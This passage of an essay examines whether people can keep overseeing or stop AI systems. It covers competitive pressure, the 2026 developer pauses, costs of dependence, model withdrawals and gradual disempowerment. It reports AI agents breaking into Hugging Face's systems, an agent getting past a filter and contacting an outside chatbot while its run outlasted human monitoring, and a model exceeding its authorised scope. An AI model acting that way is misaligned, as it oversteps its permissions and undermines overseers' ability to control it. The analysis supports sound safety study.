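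Even if adoption is slow, removing a reviewer afterwards can be quick. The manufacturer might need three years to connect purchasing agents to its accounts and suppliers, but only an afternoon to turn off the setting that requires the manager's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise a similar limit to their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They separate their forecast about jobs from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. To address misuse, they propose resilience, which means helping systems such as hospitals and power grids withstand harm and recover. In the model, resilience reduces *L*, the size of the loss, whereas liability raises the firm's share of it. If resilience cut the $50 million loss to $8 million, removing the reviewer would no longer harm society overall,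 though it could still harm the people affected.

Their third argument is that human work will shift towards control. Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. He uses radiology to show how badly people can misjudge a job's future. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doesn't think they expect this because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

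Like Gwern, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person has to approve every action, she will usually end up approving actions without properly checking them, or her firm will lose to a less safe competitor. They regard such approval as an extreme form of oversight and expect people to invent better ones. So they largely reject premise 2 for people in the loop, but they are optimistic about people who monitor the system or set its limits. Their essay leaves out military AI, where competition is strongest.

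### Where the pressure has won

Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer drones, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that can fly the last stretch to the target without a pilot. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones with such software at 70% to 80%, and of drones without it at 10% to 20%. A pilot usually still chooses the target, but an army that insisted on human control until impact would waste most of its drones.

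Pressure can also come from a customer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call the designation a concerning example of government control over AI companies.

Software companies have given AI more autonomy without any such threat. The company that He and colleagues studied let far more code through without human review when it wanted more output. This did no obvious damage, so the reviewers may have cost the company more than they saved it.

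The clearest sign of competitive pressure is that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

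This condition closely fits the two-firm example. A developer can pause without losing much business if it is far ahead, but may lose a lot if a rival is close behind. Anthropic's supporters could reply that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world is no safer. They may be right, but if every developer that considers itself careful uses this argument, none of them will pause.

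### The pauses of 2026

Within months, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work.

| Company | What it paused or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
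| OpenAI, autumn | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled for October |
| Anthropic, by December | The first stage of training for new models | Six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown partly to that incident and partly to early evidence that the company's next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work. In September an agent in training got past a filter and consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

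OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Hong's later comparison at Epoch AI included GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company has continued the series.

Anthropic's six-week delay is different. The company says it decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

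These decisions count against the strongest version of the selection argument, in which any developer that slows down loses its place, because two of the leading developers slowed down and remained among the leaders. But the pauses were short, so they give little evidence about whether a developer could stop for a year. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a company that stopped all progress for 11 days would lose about a tenth of one doubling, and one that stopped for six weeks would lose nearly two-fifths. The real losses were probably smaller, since other work continued.

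The companies may also have paused because the harm from continuing had become more likely to fall on them. After the attack on Hugging Face, everyone knew whose agents had done the damage. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That month, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and training. ITPro reads the company's statement as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He also writes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

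OpenAI describes the problem in much the same way as the two-firm table. Around the start of December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had hurt OpenAI competitively. They argued that common standards would keep cautious developers from being disadvantaged, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom adds that OpenAI made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this because it wants rules for its rivals, but it did pause before those rules were in place.

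### What OpenAI changed

A company that pauses training may still give people a smaller part in its decisions when it resumes, and the September incident shows why it might want to. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown that staff had expected didn't happen, which caused confusion.

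OpenAI responded mainly by improving its automatic barriers. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped that connection, and resumed training on 1 October. Later that month it announced that its most capable models would train without internet access until it had adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It had also used AI agents to search for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. These measures don't depend on a person reacting in time, which seems sensible given those two and a half hours.

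People still decide when a model moves from one stage to the next. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. This is close to the arrangement Narayanan and Kapoor predict, in which automatic systems handle single actions and people set the limits. But OpenAI imposed these reviews on itself, and it could drop them as Anthropic dropped its pledge.

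### Industries that kept their operators

Older industries have kept people in charge of dangerous machines for decades, despite the cost. American nuclear plants must have a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift, and airliners still carry two pilots, although autopilots do most of the flying. European regulators studied whether one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and concluded in 2025 that nobody had shown this to be as safe as current practice.

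In both industries the law makes every competitor pay for the operators, so an airline can't undercut its rivals by flying with one pilot. Accidents are also visible, investigators usually find the cause, and the companies bear much of the loss. The manufacturer's purchasing department has none of these protections.

Aviation has removed people too. A long-distance airliner of the 1940s might have carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment replaced the radio operator and the navigator. Manufacturers then designed large jets that needed no flight engineer, and American pilots' unions objected that two people couldn't fly them safely. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that they could, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared. Airlines saved a salary on every flight, but only after someone outside the industry had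 examined the evidence. A company that stops reviewing what its AI agents buy usually needs no outside approval.

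## Dependence and the cost of stopping

An airline that regretted losing its flight engineers was free to hire new ones, but it would also have needed different aircraft, because the newer jets had no seat or instrument panel for them. Premise 3 of the step-back argument, that stopping stays practical, can fail in the same way even if everyone keeps the right to stop.

### Use, reliance and dependence

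Suppose a hospital gives the scheduling of its operating theatres to an AI system. At first it only *uses* the system, because six schedulers still draw up their own version and patients would hardly notice a failure. The hospital *relies* on the system once its other plans assume the system works, so that a failure would mean cancelled operations and a difficult week. It is *dependent* when stopping would do more harm than it can bear, even if its contract allows it to stop. The same failure might ruin a small clinic and only inconvenience a large hospital group, so dependence is partly a matter of how much loss the user can withstand.

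A task is *practically reversible* if the hospital can take it back at a bearable cost with the people, skills and equipment it still has. Retired schedulers don't count, and neither do hospitals elsewhere that still schedule by hand.

The cost of stopping has three parts. The hospital loses operations during the gap before anything replaces the system. It then pays extra for a substitute, such as agency staff who schedule less efficiently. Finally, it has to rebuild its own team. Rebuilding costs money, but the time it takes usually matters more, because the hospital pays for the substitute until the new team is ready:

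cost of stopping = (daily loss × days in the gap) + (extra daily cost of the substitute × days on it) + hiring and training

With invented figures, the cost might grow like this:

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each day without a schedule | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Days before a substitute works | 1 | 10 |
| Extra daily cost of the substitute | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Days on the substitute | 10 | 180 |
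| Hiring and training | $0 | $400,000 |
| **Cost of stopping** | **$70,000** | **$3.7 million** |
| Notice the hospital must give | 30 days | 30 days |

The scheduling system becomes harder to stop for ordinary reasons, even though the contract's cancellation clause hasn't changed. The system fits in more operations, so the hospital hires more surgeons and accepts more patients, and a lost day affects more people. Five of the six schedulers leave, and the old spreadsheets no longer match the operating theatres.

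If the hospital has $3 million in reserve, it is dependent by the fifth year. But it could use the 30 days' notice to line up agency staff before switching the system off, which might cut the gap to one day and the total to $2.35 million. So it could afford a planned exit, but not an emergency stop on the day it found that the system was endangering patients. People who say they can always switch a system off usually have an emergency stop in mind.

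Dependence on an AI system can also continue after people stop using it. A software firm that drops its coding agent still has to maintain all the code the agent wrote, including parts that no employee has ever read.

### Butler's argument and the problem of farming

Samuel Butler thought that dependence of this kind was already servitude. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, he suggested that machines were evolving much as animals had, and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He proposed destroying every machine at once. If that was impossible, he argued, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

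The letter is partly a joke (Butler also imagines a courtship between steam engines), but he makes a real argument that people aren't the masters of their machines, because they can't give them up.

But people can't give up farming either. Most of the world's eight billion people would starve without it, yet hardly anyone concludes that crops rule them. Butler says in his own letter that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, but he still thinks people rule their livestock. By his own account, then, people can depend completely on something and be its master. He could reply that more and more men spent their lives tending machines, but that doesn't distinguish machines from livestock, which farmers also spend their lives tending.

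People can still change farming while it carries on. They can plant something else, ban a pesticide, buy from another farmer or break up a large estate. Dependence becomes a loss of control when people can neither do without a system nor change what it does. The hospital might be unable to stop using its scheduling system but still be in control, if it can tell the system to put cancer patients first, check that it does, and move to another supplier over the next year. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

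Control can also pass to another person. A village that buys all its food from one landlord depends on his decisions more than on his crops, because he can raise the price or refuse to sell. The hospital would be in the same position if its supplier could change how the system ranks patients and the hospital had no other supplier to turn to.

Butler's argument therefore fails as a proof, but it describes the loss of a safeguard. People who can't correct a system can still stop it if they can manage without it. Once they can't manage without it, they have to notice and correct its errors while it runs, which gets harder as the capability gap widens.

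### How dependence might build up

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe how people could reach that point with AI. They use the term "self-reinforcing dependence" for what happens once AI-run operations set the pace. AI systems begin by writing emails, then manage projects, and later run whole supply chains. Each step makes the economy faster and more complicated, so people need more AI to keep up. For example, if most steel mills used agents that made offers valid for one minute, the manufacturer would need an agent to buy steel at all.

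They use "irreversible entanglement" to describe a later stage, when nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. They compare it to society's dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

The two problems need different remedies. In the hospital's accounts, self-reinforcing dependence mainly increases the loss for each day without the system, while lost skills mainly lengthen the wait for a replacement. More training wouldn't end the manufacturer's dependence, because the market had become too fast for its twelve buyers, even if they all stayed in perfect practice.

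"Irreversible" is too strong a word for what the argument supports, since stopping can be very hard without being impossible. The comparison with power grids also partly weakens the argument. People can't do without the grid, just as they can't do without farming, but they still control it. Regulators set its rules, operators can cut off one district to save the rest, and owners replace power stations one at a time. For AI to be worse, it would also have to take over the decisions through which people might change it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen because they think firms will replace human managers with AI to avoid falling behind. But they are describing a possible future and don't measure how much of it has happened.

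The British scholar David Collingridge described why people might not act in time, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. The hospital, for example, may have no reason to leave its scheduling system until the fifth year, when the cost of leaving has risen from $70,000 in the first year to $3.7 million.

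The dilemma is a tendency, and both halves of it have exceptions. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but it stayed on sale for most of a century. Rich countries stopped producing most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer within about a decade of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, even though refrigerators and air conditioners everywhere used them. Manufacturers had substitutes, which kept the cost bearable. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply later, even if those performed slightly worse, rather than trying to forecast better.

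### Four times a system stopped

Companies and governments have already taken AI systems away from people who were using them, and large computer systems sometimes fail without anyone deciding to stop them.

| System | Who stopped it | What users had instead | How long it took or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, because of a US government order | Older Claude models | 18 days until the government lifted the order |
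| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 and February 2026 | OpenAI | Newer OpenAI models | A few days, then permanently |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The US government | Rival models and some manual work | More than seven months to remove |
| Part of Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Nobody (a software fault) | Often nothing | About 14 hours |

The US government and Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, in under five hours. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the model's release. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend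 access to Fable 5* (2026). By 9:59 p.m., programs that called either model got an error message directing them to the older Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not quantify it. The disruption was probably small for most people, since they had used Fable 5 for only three days and other Claude models still worked. Losing a model that firms had used for three years would likely be more disruptive.

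The system that users got back on 1 July had changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless coding requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the testing group BridgeMind said the model's score for fixing errors in code had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently confirmed those scores.

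OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was better by most measures, but many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and users who didn't pay couldn't choose it.

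People attached to GPT-4o wanted that particular model, so a more capable substitute didn't make up for the loss, whereas a purchasing manager would accept any model that bought steel equally well. Their protest also shows how users' dependence can make it harder for a supplier to stop offering a model. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame partly on GPT-4o. A company withdrawing a model because it was harming people might have to act against the wishes of the users most attached to it.

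The US government's use of Claude is a better test of premise 3, because people had built their work around the system. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. "We don't need it, we don't want it", he wrote (Fortune, 2026). Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because its military platforms already contained Claude, according to PBS. FedScoop found from civilian agencies' published inventories that they used it for work such as writing reports, summarising documents and coding.

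Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model allowed to run on the Pentagon's classified systems. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how much they might depend on one supplier with no alternative.

Replacing the model itself was easy. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different one is simple. The slow part was everything around it:

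- Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, the platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, because Anthropic's coding tool had helped to build its workflows.
- A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.
- Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.
- Users had to learn a new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that they would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

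Some of the people who had to carry out the order didn't want to. The Reuters investigation that gave the details about Maven, certification and Excel (Air Force Times, 2026) also described staff who were "slow-rolling" the change. The information chief at one agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. These delays are a problem for premise 4 as well as premise 3, because even a president's order depends on people who may prefer to keep the system.

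The order also came one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would soon have moved its classified work off Anthropic's products. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using them, more than a month after its own deadline, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The BBC couldn't establish why it was late. Kahn took the delay as a sign that such systems "are not just plug and play".

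The Pentagon's legal argument was that dependence on a supplier gives the supplier control, much as in the landlord example. A federal appeals court ruled in September that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't do work the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In August another court had sided with Anthropic over the wider federal restrictions, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* notes. Someone who dislikes mass surveillance may be glad that a supplier can refuse to help with it, but the supplier could also use this power for worse reasons, and a customer who can't leave would have to accept that.

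On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud data centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Snapchat, Signal and some British banks. Amazon traced the failure to automated software that had left a database's internet address blank. The software couldn't repair the mistake, so engineers fixed it by hand. CyberCube, a firm that analyses cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Some customers had arranged to run their services from another region, but many of the others had to wait for Amazon to restore service.

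### Replacing a model and doing without one

Anthropic's customers moved from one Claude model to another, and ChatGPT's users moved to GPT-5. The Pentagon banned Anthropic but never tried to do without AI. NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban* reports that OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, and that xAI, Google and Microsoft also made deals with it.

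These withdrawals are therefore poor evidence of whether anyone could stop using AI altogether, just as changing electricity supplier shows little about how a household would manage without electricity. If anything, they suggest a minimum for how long stopping would take. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace one company's models with similar ones, even with a choice of rivals and strong political backing. Going back to human analysts would presumably have taken much longer, because the Pentagon would have had to hire and train them.

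The closest thing to a test of giving up a technology people depend on comes from farming. In spring 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and told farmers to use organic methods, but there was far too little organic fertiliser. Rice harvests fell sharply, the country had to import rice, and the government abandoned most of the ban that November. It had the power to impose the ban but couldn't sustain it once food production fell. A ban phased in over ten years, with a working substitute, might have gone very differently.

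During the Amazon outage, people actually had to do without its services, but only for a day. People can put up with an outage that short because they can postpone a payment or send a message the next day, and nobody has to rebuild a team.

### Keeping a way back

The hospital could keep two of its schedulers and have them plan one day a week by hand, at an assumed cost of $200,000 a year. If the hospital had to stop using the system in the fifth year, the two could produce a rough schedule within two days instead of ten, and train new colleagues in 60 days instead of 180. Stopping would then cost $1.1 million, including $200,000 for hiring and training, instead of $3.7 million.

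Keeping the two schedulers costs $200,000 a year and saves $2.6 million if the hospital ever has to stop using the AI. On average, keeping them pays for itself if the chance of having to stop is above about 7.7% a year. At 5%, an accountant might sensibly recommend letting them go. But the hospital has only $3 million, so it could survive a bill of $1.1 million but not one of $3.7 million. It has the same reason to keep the schedulers as a household has to insure its home, even though insurance costs more than it pays out on average. A rival hospital without them would still save the $200,000 every year.

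Satellite navigation offers some evidence about what fallbacks achieve. In spring 2024, interference with GPS signals forced two Finnair planes to turn back from Tartu in Estonia. Landing there required GPS, so Finnair suspended flights to Tartu for a month while the airport set up another landing method. It kept flying to other airports in the region despite the same interference, because most airports already had an alternative to GPS.

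The US aviation regulator has kept a reduced network of radio beacons for the same purpose. A plane that loses GPS should be able to use them to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. The network is meant to get planes safely to the ground, but it wouldn't keep the whole airline timetable running. A fallback for AI could be limited in the same way. The hospital's two schedulers don't have to fit in as many operations as the system does, as long as they can get urgent patients into theatre.

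People tend to remove fallbacks they never seem to need. In 2010, the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land, because GPS had made it look redundant. Eight years later, Congress passed a law calling for a land-based backup for GPS's timing signals.

A fallback that nobody has tested may not work. Power companies keep some generators that can start without outside electricity, so that they can restart the grid after a total blackout. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators used such generators and connections to France and Morocco to restore nearly all of the supply by the next morning. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the grid came within minutes of collapse. Many of the generators reserved for restarting it were frozen or short of fuel, so the fallback might have failed in the weather most likely to make it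 necessary.

Having several suppliers shortens the disruption when one fails or changes its terms. The Pentagon's new contracts give it this protection, as long as it doesn't build everything around one supplier again. But suppliers can share a weakness. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users at the same time. Switching suppliers also wouldn't help if people wanted to stop using AI because of a flaw common to all advanced models, such as a tendency to hide mistakes from their supervisors.

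Former experts can't serve as a backup for work that people have never been able to do. If an AI system designs a chemical process that no engineer understands, the only fallbacks are an older process, another AI system or doing without the product. The older process is probably the safest choice, but only if somebody has kept the plant that runs it.

Planned interruptions can reveal a dependence while it is still easy to reduce. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes Chubby, an internal service that helped other Google programs coordinate their work. It failed so rarely that engineers began to write programs that couldn't run without it. Its operators started switching it off in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised, and engineers had to fix the programs that broke.

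The hospital could do something similar by running one day a month without its scheduling system. It would have to choose quiet days and keep urgent cases out of the trial, and it would lose some operations each time. But if planning by hand took three hours in January and nine in June, the hospital would know it was becoming dependent on the system before most of its schedulers had left.

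## Whether people keep influence when institutions no longer need them

The hospital can run one day a month without its scheduling system to learn what it would lose by giving the system up. But the nurses and patients who want the hospital to stop using it may have no way to make the managers do so. Premise 4 of the step-back argument is that the people who would stop a system still have the power to make that happen. In a country, those people are the citizens, and part of their power comes from being needed by governments and companies. AI could reduce that need.

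*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state if institutions no longer need them. The argument doesn't depend on AI systems seizing power, or even on a sudden jump in what AI can do.

### The argument in six claims

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
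2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harming people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money buys political influence and political influence makes money.
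6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Most of these are easier to accept than they look. The first is only that the systems work fairly well, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that markets have supported plenty of trade that people now find repugnant. For the fifth, they cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking.

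The third and sixth claims are more doubtful. People could keep their votes after losing their jobs, so anyone making the argument has to explain why those votes would then count for less. Weaker influence leads to helplessness only if nothing counteracts the decline first.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate influence *explicit* and the influence people have without trying *implicit*. For example, a café sells coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and about 60% of national income goes to workers, so people largely decide what the economy produces just by earning and spending.

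| | Explicit influence | Implicit influence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Boycotts, strikes, choosing an employer | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderating content | Ideas need living people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out |
| State | Votes, protests, court cases | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

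The two kinds overlap. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers.

Even in countries without fair elections, people have influence because soldiers and police can refuse orders. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed drones that followed orders would have attacked. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it properly began.

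They think people overlook implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is plausible, but the lack of such a society also makes the argument hard to test.

### When AI profits replace wages

The tax system shows how one kind of influence could drain away. Suppose a country's economy doubles in size as AI takes over most paid work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
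| Profits | $400 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Tax on profits, at 15% | $60 billion | $270 billion |
| **Total revenue** | **$240 billion** | **$330 billion** |
| **Share that comes from wages** | **75%** | **18%** |

The government has more money than before, so the problem doesn't show up in its budget. But it has less reason to invest in people. If training a class of engineers costs $1 million and raises their lifetime pay by $5 million, the government gets $1.5 million back in tax. If AI cuts the gain in pay to $1 million, it gets back $300,000. A government that cares about its citizens may still pay for the training, but it would lose money on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped push states to build schools and extend political rights.

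Citizens also lose bargaining power. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government $15 billion in tax on wages, or 6% of its yearly revenue, plus the tax on firms' lost output. Now it would cost $5 billion, or 1.5%, and most firms would carry on. If the companies that earn the profits threatened to move abroad, they would put about 80% of the government's revenue at risk.

If citizens voted to give work back to people, the government would have to give up much of its revenue, including any it pays to citizens without wages. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a general problem with redistribution. It can keep people out of poverty, but they would lose their economic leverage over the state and come to depend on its payments, which would give the state leverage over them.

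The paper *Position* (2026) recommends taxing the tokens that AI systems process, and doing so before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but a token tax would make the government more dependent on AI for revenue, which is how governments start to lose that incentive. The tax would do more for citizens' power if the money went into a fund that a later government couldn't easily take.

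All of this assumes that governments listen to people partly because they need their taxes. Researchers have studied that assumption for half a century in countries that depend on oil revenue.

### The comparison with oil states

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", one that lives on payments from abroad, mainly for oil. He observed that a government that doesn't have to tax its citizens depends on them less, and can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American revolutionary slogan.

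Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think AI will be more like oil than the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital to develop and a few companies and states will probably control it. Once those companies and states get their income from AI, they will have no economic reason to invest in people. On this view, parents may still want human teachers, but nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools.

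Some of the best evidence for the oil half of the comparison comes from countries whose oil was running out. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries before and after their production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, but even relative to the general trend among these oil producers, the gain was about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests grew, and elections became more competitive. The order of events fits the theory, though Andersen and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the decline in oil caused these changes.

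Other researchers doubt that there is a general rule. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the political harm from oil is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may have helped democracy slightly. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major oil producers.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by how much rulers feared a revolt. Oman's sultan had faced an armed rebellion in the south, and welfare spending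 was a way to stay in power.

Norway did better still. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This is encouraging for rich democracies, which would also have working institutions in place before AI arrives.

But Norway had another protection that AI might remove. Most Norwegians went on working for private employers and paying tax on their wages after the oil arrived. *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse* (Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün, 2016) distinguishes economies where people normally earn a living in the market from those where groups compete for the state's money, and treats patronage in the second kind as an important precondition for the curse. If AI took those private jobs, Norwegians would depend on the state's money, like people in the countries that oil harmed.

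AI also differs from oil in other ways, some of which make it look worse. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace soldiers and officials too, and AI won't run out. They also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, since a government with advanced AI could spot most threats early.

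AI may be less dangerous than oil in other respects. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of an openly released model, so control of AI may be less concentrated. Many AI companies' customers also need domestic consumers with money to spend, whereas oil states sell mostly to foreigners. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade land, energy and computing power with each other and do without ordinary consumers. That is possible in principle, but such an economy would be very different from any that exists.

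### Richer, with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, *relative disempowerment*, people may live well while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's spending only doubles. They can buy twice as much, but their share of spending falls from 70% to 14%, and the rest goes to other purposes, such as building more computers.

They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than their grandparents had, and produce remarkable work, but they have little influence on the states around them.

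In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run companies might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop making things that only people need because other customers pay more. Entertainment might be almost free while housing is unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction after a gradual handover of control at 50%. This is one person's judgment, and other experts' estimates differ widely.

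Relative disempowerment is harder to judge, because many people would happily give up some influence for twice the income. A lot depends on whether they could later reverse that choice. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A country that handed its planning decisions to AI but could take them back after an election wouldn't meet that definition. The danger is that people will find out too late whether they can take such decisions back.

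### Why obedience isn't enough

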